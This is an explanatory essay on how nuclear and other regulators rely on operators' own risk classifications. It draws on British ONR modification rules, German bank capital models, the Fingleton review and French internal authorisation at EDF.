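# When regulators accept an operator's own classification of how risky an activity is

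## Who decides how risky an activity is

In many regulated industries, the organisation that runs a hazardous activity also judges how hazardous each part of it is, and that judgement determines how closely a regulator looks. For example, an engineer at a nuclear power station who wants to replace a cooling pump with a newer model first fills in a form and picks a category for the change. If the engineer writes "major", the file goes to an independent reviewer, then to a safety committee and perhaps to the national regulator, which may take months to review it. If the engineer writes "minor", a colleague checks the form and fitters install the pump the following week, without any regulator seeing the file. People make similar decisions in aircraft certification, in laboratories that genetically modify organisms, and now in companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

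The engineer's choice is a *risk classification*, which assigns an activity, change or component to a class that determines how much scrutiny it gets. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the activity and must keep it safe. Here that is the company that holds the nuclear licence, and in other fields it is an aircraft maker, a laboratory or an AI developer. *Reclassification* moves something to another class, usually a lower one, as when an operator argues after ten uneventful years that a valve no longer needs the strictest testing. *Deference* is a regulator's practice of accepting the operator's classification without first redoing the analysis.

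A regulator that accepts an operator's classification can still check it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, requires every licensed site to classify its changes by their safety significance. *LC22*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, tells them to sample open changes and check whether each is in the right category. They also check whether an operator has split one large change into several small ones to get a lower classification. ONR can order a site to halt a change, which may then resume only with ONR's consent. This is a form of *call-in power*, a regulator's power to examine, stop or reclassify an activity that would normally go ahead without its involvement.

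### From prior approval to no duty at all

Once an activity has a risk class, regulators can deal with it in several ways, which differ mainly in how early the regulator can step in.

| Arrangement | What the operator must do | When the regulator can first step in |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Apply, and wait for agreement | Before the activity starts |
| Notification with time to object | Tell the regulator, then wait out a fixed period | Before the activity starts, if it objects in time |
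| Registration | Enter the activity on an official list, then start | Once the entry appears |
| Records open to inspection | Write down the class and the reasons, and keep the file | When an inspector asks for the file |
| No duty | Nothing | When an accident or a complaint brings the matter to light |

A single industry often uses more than one of these arrangements, and the class determines which applies. Changes in the top British nuclear category, for instance, usually need prior approval. Airlines have long needed it too. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, described how an airline that wanted to fly a new route wrote its own flight path, approach altitudes and list of survival equipment, and could fly only after the national aviation authority had agreed to them. He also described a case near the other end of the range, in which American companies that produced, stored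 or distributed oil had to write a plan for preventing and containing spills and have a professional engineer certify it. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only if oil spilled.

If a regulator is too busy to review an activity, the activity is delayed under prior approval but can go ahead under notification once the waiting period ends. Registration involves no waiting period, but it still gives the regulator a list of who is doing what. Without that list, an inspector may not know whose files to ask for.

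### Why regulators defer

The most obvious reason regulators rely on operators' classifications is that there are too many activities for regulators to check themselves. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how state and private regulation can work together, cited a 1989 estimate that the American government monitored only 1 or 2 percent of the safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year, even though the United States is one of the richest countries and one would expect close supervision of nuclear power.

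The operator also tends to know more than the regulator. During his fieldwork on the drug industry, Braithwaite visited an Australian subsidiary whose American headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, usually for over a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Company inspectors could ask anyone anything, while an executive at an American drug company described telling staff to answer government inspectors' questions but volunteer nothing. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them, which government inspectors had no legal authority to do. These were among the more reputable companies, so their practices are weak evidence of what the average operator does.

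Requiring approval also causes delay. In 1973 the United States Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing in the proceedings. Most approvals are far quicker. American mine-safety officials told Braithwaite that a typical plan for roof supports, dust or ventilation took them a couple of working days, whereas an unusual plan could take thirty. A good classification scheme would send reviewers to the unusual plans and let the others through, but the person best placed to identify the unusual plans works for the operator.

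Braithwaite's answer to this difficulty was *enforced self-regulation*, which he later developed with Ayres. Each company writes safety rules to fit its own business, and the regulator ratifies them or sends them back. An internal compliance group then does most of the policing, while government inspectors audit the group and make occasional spot checks. Breaking a ratified rule is an offence. If managers overrule the compliance group, its director must tell the regulator or commit a crime. Ayres and Braithwaite place the scheme midway between voluntary self-regulation and direct government control, with the regulator ready to use harsher methods when a company abuses its freedom. Classification by operators fits this pattern when the regulator has agreed the classes and the operator applies them case by case. The weak point is the independence of the people inside the company, and Braithwaite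 conceded that no rule could fully guarantee it. However, he found drug companies in which only the president could overrule a quality decision, and only in writing. He thought few presidents would take that personal risk for one batch of product.

### What an operator gains from a low class

The objection to trusting companies, as Ayres and Braithwaite put it, is that a company may be more capable than the government of regulating itself but not more willing. An employee who puts an activity in a low-risk class saves the employer money and time, and so has a reason unrelated to safety for choosing that class.

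An operator can have a strong financial incentive to classify its activity as less risky than it is. If a low class saves the operator 10 million in analysis, testing and delay, and the penalty for misclassifying is 50 million, under-classifying pays on average whenever the chance of detection is below 20 percent. In general, the break-even chance of detection equals the saving divided by the penalty. A regulator that caught only one misclassification in fifty would therefore need a penalty above 500 million to remove the incentive. If an operator that gets caught must also go through the full review, it loses the saving as well, and the break-even chance in the first example drops to 10/60, or about 17 percent.

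Making the top class stricter can backfire. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that as a standard tightens, the cost of complying rises while the expected cost of breaking the rule stays much the same. Some companies then stop complying, and past a certain point the tighter standard can produce worse results overall. In the example, if a heavier review raises the amount saved by choosing a low class to 20 million, the break-even chance of detection doubles to 40 percent. The operator also partly controls the chance of detection, because a low class keeps inspectors away from the file.

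This sum leaves out several things. Many wrong classifications are honest mistakes, and a penalty does little to deter an engineer who believes the form is correct. Having a second person check the form would do more. Accidents and lost reputation also cost money, and an accident can cost far more than any fine. The American company Allied Chemical earned about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone. According to Braithwaite, its unlawful discharges into the James River eventually cost it almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary restitution, or about fifty years of that profit. A company that had worked this out beforehand would have stopped, but Allied's chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. The sum also treats the operator as one person, when the employee who fills in the form may be under pressure to meet a deadline and never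 have to think about the fine.

### A measurement from German banks

It is hard to tell whether operators understate their risks, because outsiders rarely have a second, disinterested estimate of the same risk, but banking provided one. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors or the state. Until 2007 the rules set a fixed capital requirement for each broad group of loans. An international agreement known as Basel II then let banks use their own statistical models instead. A bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and the lower its estimate, the less capital it needed.

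Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new method. Supervisors had to approve each model before the bank could use it to set capital, and they worked through the banks' loan portfolios one at a time over several years. During that time, a bank had some loans under the new method and others under the old one. It reported default estimates for all of them, but the estimates affected its required capital only for loans under the new method. Many companies also borrowed from more than one bank. For the same company in the same year, the researchers could therefore compare the default estimate of a bank that gained from a low number with that of a bank that did not.

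The banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital than where they did not. Actual defaults are consistent with this. Between 2008 and 2012 the banks predicted that 1.8 percent of the loans under their own models would default in a year, and 2.6 percent did. For their loans still under the older rules, they predicted 2.6 percent, and 2.2 percent defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that using real default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the loans under the banks' own models by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

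The pattern within those loans makes innocent error a less likely explanation. The gap was widest on very safe loans, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the real default rate was almost ten times the reported one, compared with about 1.2 times in the riskiest quarter. Banks that were shorter of capital reported lower estimates for the same company in the same year. The banks also charged higher interest on the own-model loans, which suggests to the researchers that the banks knew these loans were risky. They do not allege fraud, and they allow that some of the gap may be unintentional, since the bank with the most optimistic view of a borrower is the most likely to win its business.

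This regime was stricter than simply deferring to the banks. Supervisors had examined the models in advance, and the banks had to validate them every year. The estimates were still biased, mostly for loans made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when the new method was introduced, and a supervisor could easily have spotted a sudden fall in those.

However, the study concerns financial risk, and its figures do not carry over to reactors or aircraft. An engineer who misjudges a pump may endanger colleagues, and a loan officer does not have that reason to be careful. Defaults are also common enough to count. The study used almost 238,000 yearly records of own-model loans, while a nuclear regulator has far fewer accidents to check an operator's estimates against. If operators in such fields do tend to choose low risk classes, a regulator could take much longer to notice.

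### Whether existing safeguards should count

Much of the argument over an activity's risk class is about the protection already in place. *Defence in depth* means protection by several successive layers, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. A tank of acid might have a gauge that staff watch, a valve that closes automatically when the tank is nearly full, and a wall around the base to hold a spill. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all fail together is very small. A *common-cause failure* is one event or flaw that disables several layers at once. If the gauge and the valve rely on the same sensor, a stuck sensor disables both, so the tank has fewer independent layers than someone would count from the drawings.

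The *unmitigated consequence* of an activity is the harm it could do if no safety system or human intervention worked. For the tank, that is all of the acid on the ground with no wall to hold it, which puts the tank in a high class. A *mitigated classification* takes the gauge, the valve and the wall into account, and may put the same tank in a low class. Neither method is obviously wrong, so whether existing safeguards should count is a recurring question wherever operators classify their own activities.

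There are practical reasons to count safeguards when classifying an activity's risk. The safeguards are real, and the operator has paid for them. A scheme that ignored them would put nearly every hazardous activity in the top class, and the few available reviewers would spend their time on well-protected tanks. Operators would also have less reason to add more safeguards. ONR takes the opposite approach in at least one respect, since its top category includes changes that could substantially increase radiological risk if badly planned or carried out.

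The case against accepting an operator's classification is that a low risk class removes outside review, one of the main ways to check the assumptions behind that class. An operator that counts on three layers of protection assumes that all three work and that no single fault can defeat them together. The problem is worse when the proposed change affects a safeguard. For example, an engineer might classify replacing the sensor on an acid tank as a minor change because an automatic valve would stop any overflow, even though the valve depends on readings from that sensor.

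## Changes at British nuclear sites

Every nuclear site licence in Britain carries the same set of standard conditions. Licence Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant, which include any alteration to buildings, plant, operations, processes or safety cases, as well as repairs and replacements. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. A new pump, a rewritten procedure, a software update and a plan to bypass an interlock for an afternoon all count as modifications.

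### From proposal to installation

The operator writes its own arrangements for controlling modifications, which must classify each modification by its safety significance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require its approval for any part of the arrangements, and the operator then needs ONR's agreement to change that part. ONR can therefore approve the classification scheme and leave the operator to apply it, much as in enforced self-regulation.

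An engineer who wants to make a change describes it and proposes a category. Colleagues prepare a safety assessment, with the level of detail depending on the category, and a manager with the right authority has to agree to it. In the higher categories, an independent assessor also reviews the proposal, and the site's nuclear safety committee, a panel that advises the operator, considers it. The file then goes to ONR if the category requires it. ONR expects the operator to finish its internal review first and leave time for this step. Work may proceed in stages separated by *hold points*, where it must stop until a named person or body allows it to continue. Afterwards the operator tests the new equipment, updates the drawings, instructions and training, and closes the file.

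ONR's *primary powers*, which include approval and consent, come from the licence, and each use requires a formal legal document. With ONR's agreement, an operator can also write less formal steps into its own arrangements, such as a duty to notify ONR of certain modifications. These *derived powers* let ONR examine a proposal without the full legal process.

ONR's guide for inspectors, which it reissued in April 2026, sets out four categories that an operator's scheme might contain.

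| Category | What the change could do if badly planned or carried out | Where the hazard would fall | ONR's usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | Substantially increase radiological risk; changes that would significantly alter the safety arguments also belong here | Significant off site, for example more than 5 mSv | Approves before work starts |
| 2 or B | Cause a significant but less serious increase in hazard, with the safety principles intact | Significant on site, low off site | Receives information under agreed procedures |
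| 3 or C | No significant increase in risk | Minor inside the building, very low off site | None normally |
| 4 or D | Nothing that affects nuclear safety | Local work area only, negligible off site | None normally |

The millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose. People in Britain receive about 2.7 mSv a year on average, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the prime minister by the economist John Fingleton. On the standard model, each millisievert adds about 0.005 percentage points to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. A dose of 5 mSv adds about 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000, and is five times the annual legal limit for a member of the public during normal operation.

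The line between categories 2 and 3 matters most for outside oversight, because ONR does not normally consider anything below it. ONR's guide gives three descriptions of a category 3 modification: it has minor or no consequences for safety, it affects only items unimportant to safety, and it could not create a significant hazard even if done badly. The guide introduces these as alternatives but joins them with "and", so it is unclear whether a modification must meet all three. If one is enough, an engineer could justify category 3 by the minor consequences of a job done properly, without considering what would happen if it went wrong.

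### Assuming that nothing else works

Under a later rule in the guide, which closes much of that gap, inspectors should check that the operator has classified each modification by its unmitigated consequence. The engineer therefore has to assume that somebody gets the modification wrong and that nothing afterwards catches the mistake. ONR adds that inadequate internal challenge and advice has contributed to major accidents. If an operator picks too low a category, the modification receives less of that challenge.

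As an exception, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allows some operators' arrangements to give limited credit for safeguards at an existing facility if the safety systems are proven and the modification clearly does not affect them.

In an example with invented figures, an engineer wants to replace the electronic controller that regulates the cooling water for a steel tank of hot radioactive liquid. If the new controller failed and no other safeguard worked, the liquid would boil and radioactive particles would drift off the site, giving a person at the fence a dose of 40 mSv. That is eight times the 5 mSv in ONR's example, so the replacement belongs in category 1 and normally needs ONR's approval first.

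The building has a filter that traps 99 percent of the particles. If the engineer counts the filter, the dose at the fence drops from 40 mSv to 0.4 mSv. The off-site hazard now looks low, so the same controller moves to category 2, although workers inside the building could still be in serious danger. ONR receives information about the work but no longer has to approve it.

The result depends on the filter's efficiency, so an engineer who counts the filter is also relying on somebody's test of it. If the filter traps a fraction *f* of the particles, the dose at the fence is 40 × (1 − *f*) mSv, which is below 5 mSv whenever *f* is above 87.5 percent. If the filter trapped only 80 percent, the dose would be 8 mSv and the controller would stay in category 1.

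ONR's conditions for the exception are meant to exclude weak claims of this kind. There must be sound evidence that the filter works, and neither the new controller nor the work of fitting it may affect the filter. If the fitters have to cut the power to the fans that draw air through the filter, the engineer cannot count it. The filter must also withstand the particular fault. Tests in dry air would be weak evidence of this, because steam from a boiling tank could soak the filter and weaken it. The filter must also work without further action by anyone. The engineer could not count a plan for staff to connect a hose to the tank within four hours, even if they had practised it often.

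Under the unmitigated rule, some jobs at a hazardous plant still fall below the top category. Repainting a handrail beside the tank, for example, cannot release the liquid, however badly it is done. But a job cannot be placed in a lower category on the grounds that the controller is unlikely to fail, and this is the rule's biggest difference from the probabilistic ranking of equipment at American reactors.

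Lower-hazard sites may use different criteria, since nothing there could cause the worst kind of release. ONR still expects their internal reviewers and safety committees to examine the more significant modifications, but it does not expect the sites to routinely send these modifications to ONR.

### Who checks the category

Most of the checking happens inside the company. Besides the independent assessor and the safety committee, ONR expects each operator to maintain a *design authority*, a group that understands how the plant is meant to work and reviews proposed modifications. When contractors do the design work, this group must be able to specify the work and judge the result. These internal checks depend on reviewers being willing to tell a colleague that a category is too low.

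ONR does its own check by sampling open modifications, and the guide sets no sample size. A small job could start and finish between two inspections. Inspectors also check the operator's register of current and planned modifications, which helps them see how several jobs fit together.

The rule against splitting a job into smaller proposals matters because minor changes can add up to a serious risk. Suppose an engineer proposes to replace a plant's four identical controllers with a new model, one at a time. Each replacement looks minor because the other three controllers still work. But after the last one, all four run the same new software, and one flaw could disable them together. ONR allows work in stages, but where necessary it wants a "master" proposal that covers the whole job, and it tells inspectors to consider the combined effect, including common-cause failure.

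ONR's power to halt a modification is a strong one, but ONR can use it only on work it knows about.

### Approvals that ONR dropped and one that it kept

Operating rules set the limits within which a reactor must stay. EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, which operated the reactor fleet, had to get ONR's approval to change any operating rule that ONR had previously approved, however little the change mattered for safety. In 2016, ONR concluded in its *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23* that this was unnecessarily onerous, and that in future it would require approval only for the changes with the highest safety significance. It said that inspectors could then concentrate on issues that affect safety, and that the rest of the nuclear industry already worked this way.

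The judgement of significance now determined whether EDF needed approval, whereas previously it had made no difference. Mark Foy, then a programme director at ONR, said the regulator would retain the same level of oversight. That is hard to reconcile with giving up approvals, unless inspectors used the time they saved to look at the same rules in another way.

ONR went further in 2025 by ending the requirement that operators of 14 former reactor and low-level waste sites get its approval for any amendment to their top-level emergency plans. Each approval had required at least one specialist, a site or project inspector, a more senior reviewer and a director to sign the document, whatever the safety classification of the change. ONR ended the requirement without a request from any operator (*PR-01653 Withdrawal of formal permissioning of Site Emergency Plans*, 2025). It had already done the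 same at Bradwell, another former reactor site, in 2018.

ONR's main argument was that these sites could release very little radioactive material beyond the fence, even if safety measures failed after an incident. They hold hardly any used fuel, a nuclear chain reaction is not a significant possibility, and the remaining material mainly endangers workers on site. ONR left out Dounreay, Springfields and Capenhurst because their hazards differ. Operators must still have adequate emergency arrangements, and ONR still watches their exercises, inspects their compliance and visits roughly once a quarter. It can bring back the approval requirement if necessary.

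The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose standards ONR has to adopt, expects operators to submit emergency plans to the regulator "for approval", which its glossary defines as any form of consent. ONR judged that routine visits, exercises and inspections would satisfy this. That step in the reasoning is less convincing, because an inspector who learns of an amendment at the next quarterly visit has not consented to it in any ordinary sense. The practical risk is probably small, though, because these sites hold so little material.

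EDF shuts down Sizewell B, Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor, every 18 months for refuelling and maintenance. Since 1996, each restart has required ONR's consent, and EDF cannot avoid this by classifying a restart as routine. ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026), dated July and posted in August, describes how ONR reached its decision after the shutdown that began on 22 May 2026. ONR said the purpose was to confirm that competent people had done the required maintenance and that EDF had dealt with any safety problems or justified postponing work.

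ONR's specialists examined the fuel, metal structures, control systems, buildings and radiation protection, and its operational inspectors sampled the maintenance work. Alarms during the shutdown had suggested a loose part in one of the steam generators, where water from the reactor heats a separate water supply to make steam. EDF searched and found no loose part, no damage and no clear cause for the alarms. ONR accepted that EDF could restart the reactor within its existing safety case, with extra guidance for the staff restarting it.

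Even here, ONR did not redo all of EDF's work. Four leak tests were outstanding when it recommended consent, and it relied on EDF to finish them before or during the restart. EDF's internal assurance team had issued an interim statement but not the required final one. Early in the shutdown, the same team had found shortfalls, including in how the station applied defence in depth. That is some evidence that the team was willing to criticise its own employer, and it gave ONR more to rely on than EDF's assurances.

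### The case that regulation is disproportionate

In February 2025 the government set up a taskforce under Fingleton, a former head of Britain's competition regulator, to speed up nuclear projects without compromising safety. The taskforce's final report, published in November 2025 with 47 recommendations, attributes Britain's high nuclear costs partly to regulation. Fingleton argues that regulators and operators have become so averse to risk that they spend large sums on tiny improvements.

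Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation uses numerical objectives to show inspectors when to stop pressing for further reductions. One objective is based on a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, which British safety regulators treat as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. In the standard model, the added risk of death is 5 percent per sievert, so this risk corresponds to a dose of 0.02 mSv a year (0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts). This is a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight and less than a hundredth of the average annual dose in Britain.

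Inspectors are supposed to treat 0.02 mSv as the level at which further scrutiny is not worth their time, but Fingleton found that both they and operators treat it as a target. Regulators also lowered some dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, though estimates of radiation risk had changed little. Companies that do better than the standard can therefore help bring about a stricter one.

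Another complaint is about how much a safety measure must cost before an operator can refuse it. Courts have often held that the operator must adopt a measure unless its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit. According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry has read this as a factor of 10 at the upper limit of tolerable risk and a factor of 1 at the objective, so an operator at the upper limit would have to spend up to £10 million on a measure with £1 million of benefit. Fingleton wants Parliament to replace the test with ordinary proportionality.

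The report also describes the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese-American design. Some inspectors objected to the position of its used-fuel pool and cited a 30 cm limit on lifting at Sizewell B, although the two reactors differ fundamentally. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the company had spent considerable time and money.

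Operators rarely challenge the regulator. One told the taskforce that it had rejected a cheaper manufacturing method partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, pressed for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

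These examples contrast with the evidence from German banks, which understated risk when doing so saved them capital. Fingleton's explanation is that much of the nuclear industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to cut costs. A company that can pass its costs on to customers or taxpayers gains less from a low risk class, and may prefer a high one that nobody will question. A regulator therefore needs to know who pays for the extra scrutiny before it can guess whether an operator will classify risks too high or too low.

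The taskforce took much of its evidence in confidence and did not cite sources for its case studies, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The reactor examples also mostly concern new designs and large projects, so they are weak evidence on whether operators put everyday modifications in too high a category.

Fingleton directly addressed whether safeguards should count, but in nature conservation. Developers must screen a project for harm to protected habitats, and a court ruling prevents them from counting protective measures at that stage. As a result, more projects go on to a full assessment, much as the cooling controller goes to ONR when the engineer ignores the filter. Fingleton recommended letting developers count the measures from the start. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers agreed to legislate for this, but only for measures proven to work, a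 limit similar to ONR's exception for proven safety systems.

### The replies, and what has changed

ONR had answered an interim version of the report two months before the final one. Grant (2025), in *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, conceded on the regulator's behalf that operators seldom challenge its decisions and rarely submit a numerical comparison of costs and benefits. She also mentioned an independent review of ONR's culture that had noted a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. ONR still considered the framework behind its risk targets useful. As evidence that it could be proportionate, Grant cited a £40 million filtered vent that an international safety exercise had recommended for Sizewell B after the Fukushima accident. ONR agreed that EDF could wait to fit the vent until it extended the reactor's life.

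Grant's most relevant point for classification was that ONR does not accept years of trouble-free operation in other countries as evidence that a design is safe, because a plant has to survive events too rare to show up in that record. The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had run for many years before the 2011 tsunami. The same objection applies to an operator that wants a lower class for a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong so far. Ten trouble-free years may show that a valve opens reliably in routine tests, but they are very weak evidence of how it would behave in a severe earthquake.

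The industry welcomed the final report. Tom Greatrex, head of the Nuclear Industry Association, said in The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform* that the proposals would make projects faster and cheaper while keeping Britain's strong safety record. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers were more guarded. Their *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* says that safety cases will still need enough technical detail to satisfy ONR, even though the government wants them shorter. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*, also from the chambers, notes that environmental groups responded negatively and describes the reforms as a shift in the balance between efficiency and precaution.

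The government accepted all the recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, if Parliament's timetable allows. It called the 0.02 mSv target overly conservative. However, it did not change the legal dose limits or the standard model of radiation risk, and it asked an expert panel to report by June 2026 on how the industry should define tolerable risk. It also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions.

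ONR has published revised guidance on safety cases and set up a group to coordinate the nuclear regulators (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). But the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). Some of the clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

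ONR's sponsorship also moved from the work and pensions department to the energy department on 1 August 2026, according to ONR's annual report. Fingleton had considered such a move but made no recommendation, partly because some people feared for ONR's independence under a department that promotes nuclear power.

The operators' performance is also a reason to be cautious about deferring to them further. In October 2026, ONR's chief inspector judged the industry safe but its performance variable (nuclear-news, *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership*, 2026). EDF's Hartlepool power station had moved into "significantly enhanced" regulatory attention, and an operator under that kind of scrutiny is a poor candidate for more freedom to classify its own work.

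None of this has yet changed how operators classify modifications. When ONR reissued its guide to Licence Condition 22 in April 2026, it shortened the guide and moved it to a new template, but kept the rule on unmitigated consequence. The rule could still be discussed in the government's promised review of ONR guidance, which covers inspection guides of this type. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. It consulted on them until 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

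## Internal authorisation at French nuclear sites

British operators classify their own modifications, but ONR still approves the most hazardous ones. For some operations, the French nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), also let the operator grant the approval. Under this system, called *internal authorisation*, a panel of company experts reviewed a proposal and a company manager authorised it. ASN supervised the system but did not decide each case.

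The regulator, ASN, divided operations into three groups in *Safe Decommissioning of Basic Nuclear Installations*, a chapter of its annual report on 2008. Operations with high stakes for safety or radiation protection need ASN's prior approval. Those with low or no stakes are the operator's responsibility. The middle group covers operations that have significant stakes but do not undermine the scenarios used to show that the site is safe. ASN let operators authorise these themselves if they set up systematic internal checks with sufficient guarantees of quality, independence and transparency.

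Internal authorisation began at the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), a public research body. At ASN's request, the CEA drew up a procedure for minor operations, which ASN approved in 2002 and gradually extended. In February 2004, ASN let Électricité de France (EDF) use internal authorisation at the reactors it was dismantling. Dismantling keeps changing the state of a site, so EDF constantly had to update the safety documents.

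A government decree of November 2007 gave the system a legal basis. On 11 July 2008 the regulator, ASN, adopted decision 2008-DC-0106, which set requirements for internal authorisation at all major nuclear sites. EDF then had until September 2009 to submit its dismantling procedure for formal approval. ASN's *Décision n° 2010-DC-0203* (2010) approved a similar system for the La Hague plants, where AREVA NC reprocessed used fuel.

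### Inside the company

Internal authorisation exempted operators from the normal requirement to declare a modification to ASN in advance or obtain its agreement. Two 2014 ASN decisions for EDF's reactors list the records EDF must keep, and the list shows how a proposal moved through the company.

The department that wanted the change wrote a file and a summary, in which it vouched that the file was complete and that internal authorisation was the right route. The president of the internal panel appointed one expert, who could consult others, to examine the file. The panel then met and gave an opinion, which a designated manager considered before making the decision. EDF's internal auditors checked how the system was working.

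The panel was therefore separate from the department making the request, but still part of EDF. Neither 2014 decision requires an outside member or states that an unfavourable opinion blocks the operation. EDF did have to keep each expert's career record and justify any change in the panel's membership, which would help an inspector notice if managers had replaced an awkward expert with a compliant one.

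Neither decision sets out a procedure for withdrawing the permission. However, ASN could narrow the system by ruling that a category of operation needed ASN's agreement, and EDF could not change the internal procedure without ASN's consent. ASN could also stop work on site, as it did the first time EDF used the system.

### Low water and restarts

EDF used internal authorisation at working reactors for two operations that seem too important for that procedure. *EDF Nuclear Power Plants*, another chapter of ASN's report on 2008, confirms that EDF used it in both cases.

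During *mid-loop operation*, staff lower the water in a shut-down reactor until it only partly fills the large pipes connected to the reactor vessel. They do this for some maintenance while the fuel is still in the vessel. The fuel continues to give off heat, which pumps carry away by circulating the water. The low water level can cause this cooling to fail, because the pumps can draw in air and stop working. It also leaves less water to absorb the heat if cooling fails.

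The other internally authorised operation is restarting a reactor after a shutdown without significant maintenance, an arrangement ASN dates to early 2005. ASN itself continued to authorise restarts after refuelling, as ONR does at Sizewell B.

Only EDF's management or the plant's management could authorise either operation. An independent internal body that included the safety and quality managers had to review the case first. EDF also checked how the process was working and reported to ASN.

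ASN's stated reason was that these operations were particularly sensitive, so it had asked EDF to supervise them more closely. That explains the extra internal checks but not why EDF's approval could replace ASN's. It is also hard to reconcile with ASN's rule that high-stakes operations need ASN's approval. Timing may have been a practical reason, since both operations depend on how a shutdown progresses and a regulator's review could delay them.

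At an illustrative price of €50 per megawatt-hour, a delay that keeps a 900-megawatt reactor idle for a day loses the operator about €1.1 million in sales (900 × 24 × 50). Plant managers therefore have a reason to describe maintenance as insignificant. The rules on shutdowns and restarts in ASN's *Décision n° 2014-DC-0444* (2014) apply whenever EDF replaces fuel, makes a modification that needs a legal procedure, or maintains equipment important for protection. It is easier for an inspector to check those facts than to judge whether maintenance was "significant".

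### Fuel and control rods

EDF applied in April 2012 to authorise some changes to fuel and reactor cores itself. ASN agreed almost two years later in *Décision n° 2014-DC-0425 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 8 avril 2014* (2014), which covers all 19 of EDF's nuclear power stations. ASN's first reason was that whoever runs a hazardous activity is responsible for its safety, and internal authorisation reinforces that responsibility. The second was that EDF's internal checks met the requirements of the 2007 decree. The third was that the criteria, which EDF had proposed and ASN had amended, limited the exemption to minor operations.

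An operation counted as minor only if it met seven conditions. It had to rely on safety methods and criteria that were already validated, and it could not alter the systems that protect and monitor the core. It had to leave the safety report's conclusions unchanged and preserve existing safety margins. It could not increase workers' radiation doses, affect accident procedures or most operating limits, or increase the amount or harmfulness of waste. It also could not cause a loss of information that might undermine the software used in safety calculations.

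The operation also had to belong to one of four categories.

| Category | What EDF could authorise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes to fuel assemblies or control-rod clusters | Several reactors have already used them, and safety margins remain intact |
| 2 | Loading experimental or demonstration fuel, or keeping it in the reactor longer | Four assemblies at most |
| 3 | Changes to the rules for certain restart tests and instrument calibrations | The principles, methods and aims of the tests stay the same |
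| 4 | New tools for examining or repairing fuel, and adaptations for new transport packaging | Fuel tools are used only in the fuel building |

These tests compare an operation with the existing safety case, so they take existing safeguards into account, unlike the British rule on unmitigated consequence. French reactors rely on three successive barriers: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. A poor change to the fuel could weaken the cladding while the other two barriers remained in place. ASN limited its reliance on these barriers by excluding changes to the core's protection systems from the scheme.

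Category 1 requires that several reactors have already used the fuel, but years of normal operation provide little evidence about rare accidents, as ONR argued about foreign reactor designs. The separate requirement to preserve safety margins is therefore more important. EDF's reactors are also built to a few standard designs, so the same change could be made at many of them, along with any flaw that the panel missed. EDF had to send ASN the updated safety documents before the first reactor received such a change.

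ASN could check EDF's classifications before the panel considered them. Each year EDF had to send a list of the operations it expected to authorise, explaining why each was minor and which category it belonged to. If an operation was not on the list, EDF normally had to notify ASN at least three weeks before the panel first met. In urgent cases EDF could delay notification until it issued the authorisation. The arrangement resembles notification with time to object, although the decision gives ASN no fixed period for objecting.

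EDF's annual report then had to identify operations on which the panel had expressed reservations or given an unfavourable opinion, and those on which the president had had to settle a disagreement. An inspector with time for only a few files could start with these. For experimental fuel, EDF also had to send monitoring results after every operating cycle.

### Temporary departures from operating limits

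A reactor's technical operating specifications set out, among other things, its permitted temperatures and pressures, the equipment that must be available, and what staff must do if some of it fails. An operator sometimes needs to depart from them temporarily, for example when they allow 14 days to repair a pump but a replacement part will take 20 days to arrive. Under ASN's *Décision n°2014-DC-0452 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 24 juillet 2014* (2014), EDF could authorise some of these departures itself.

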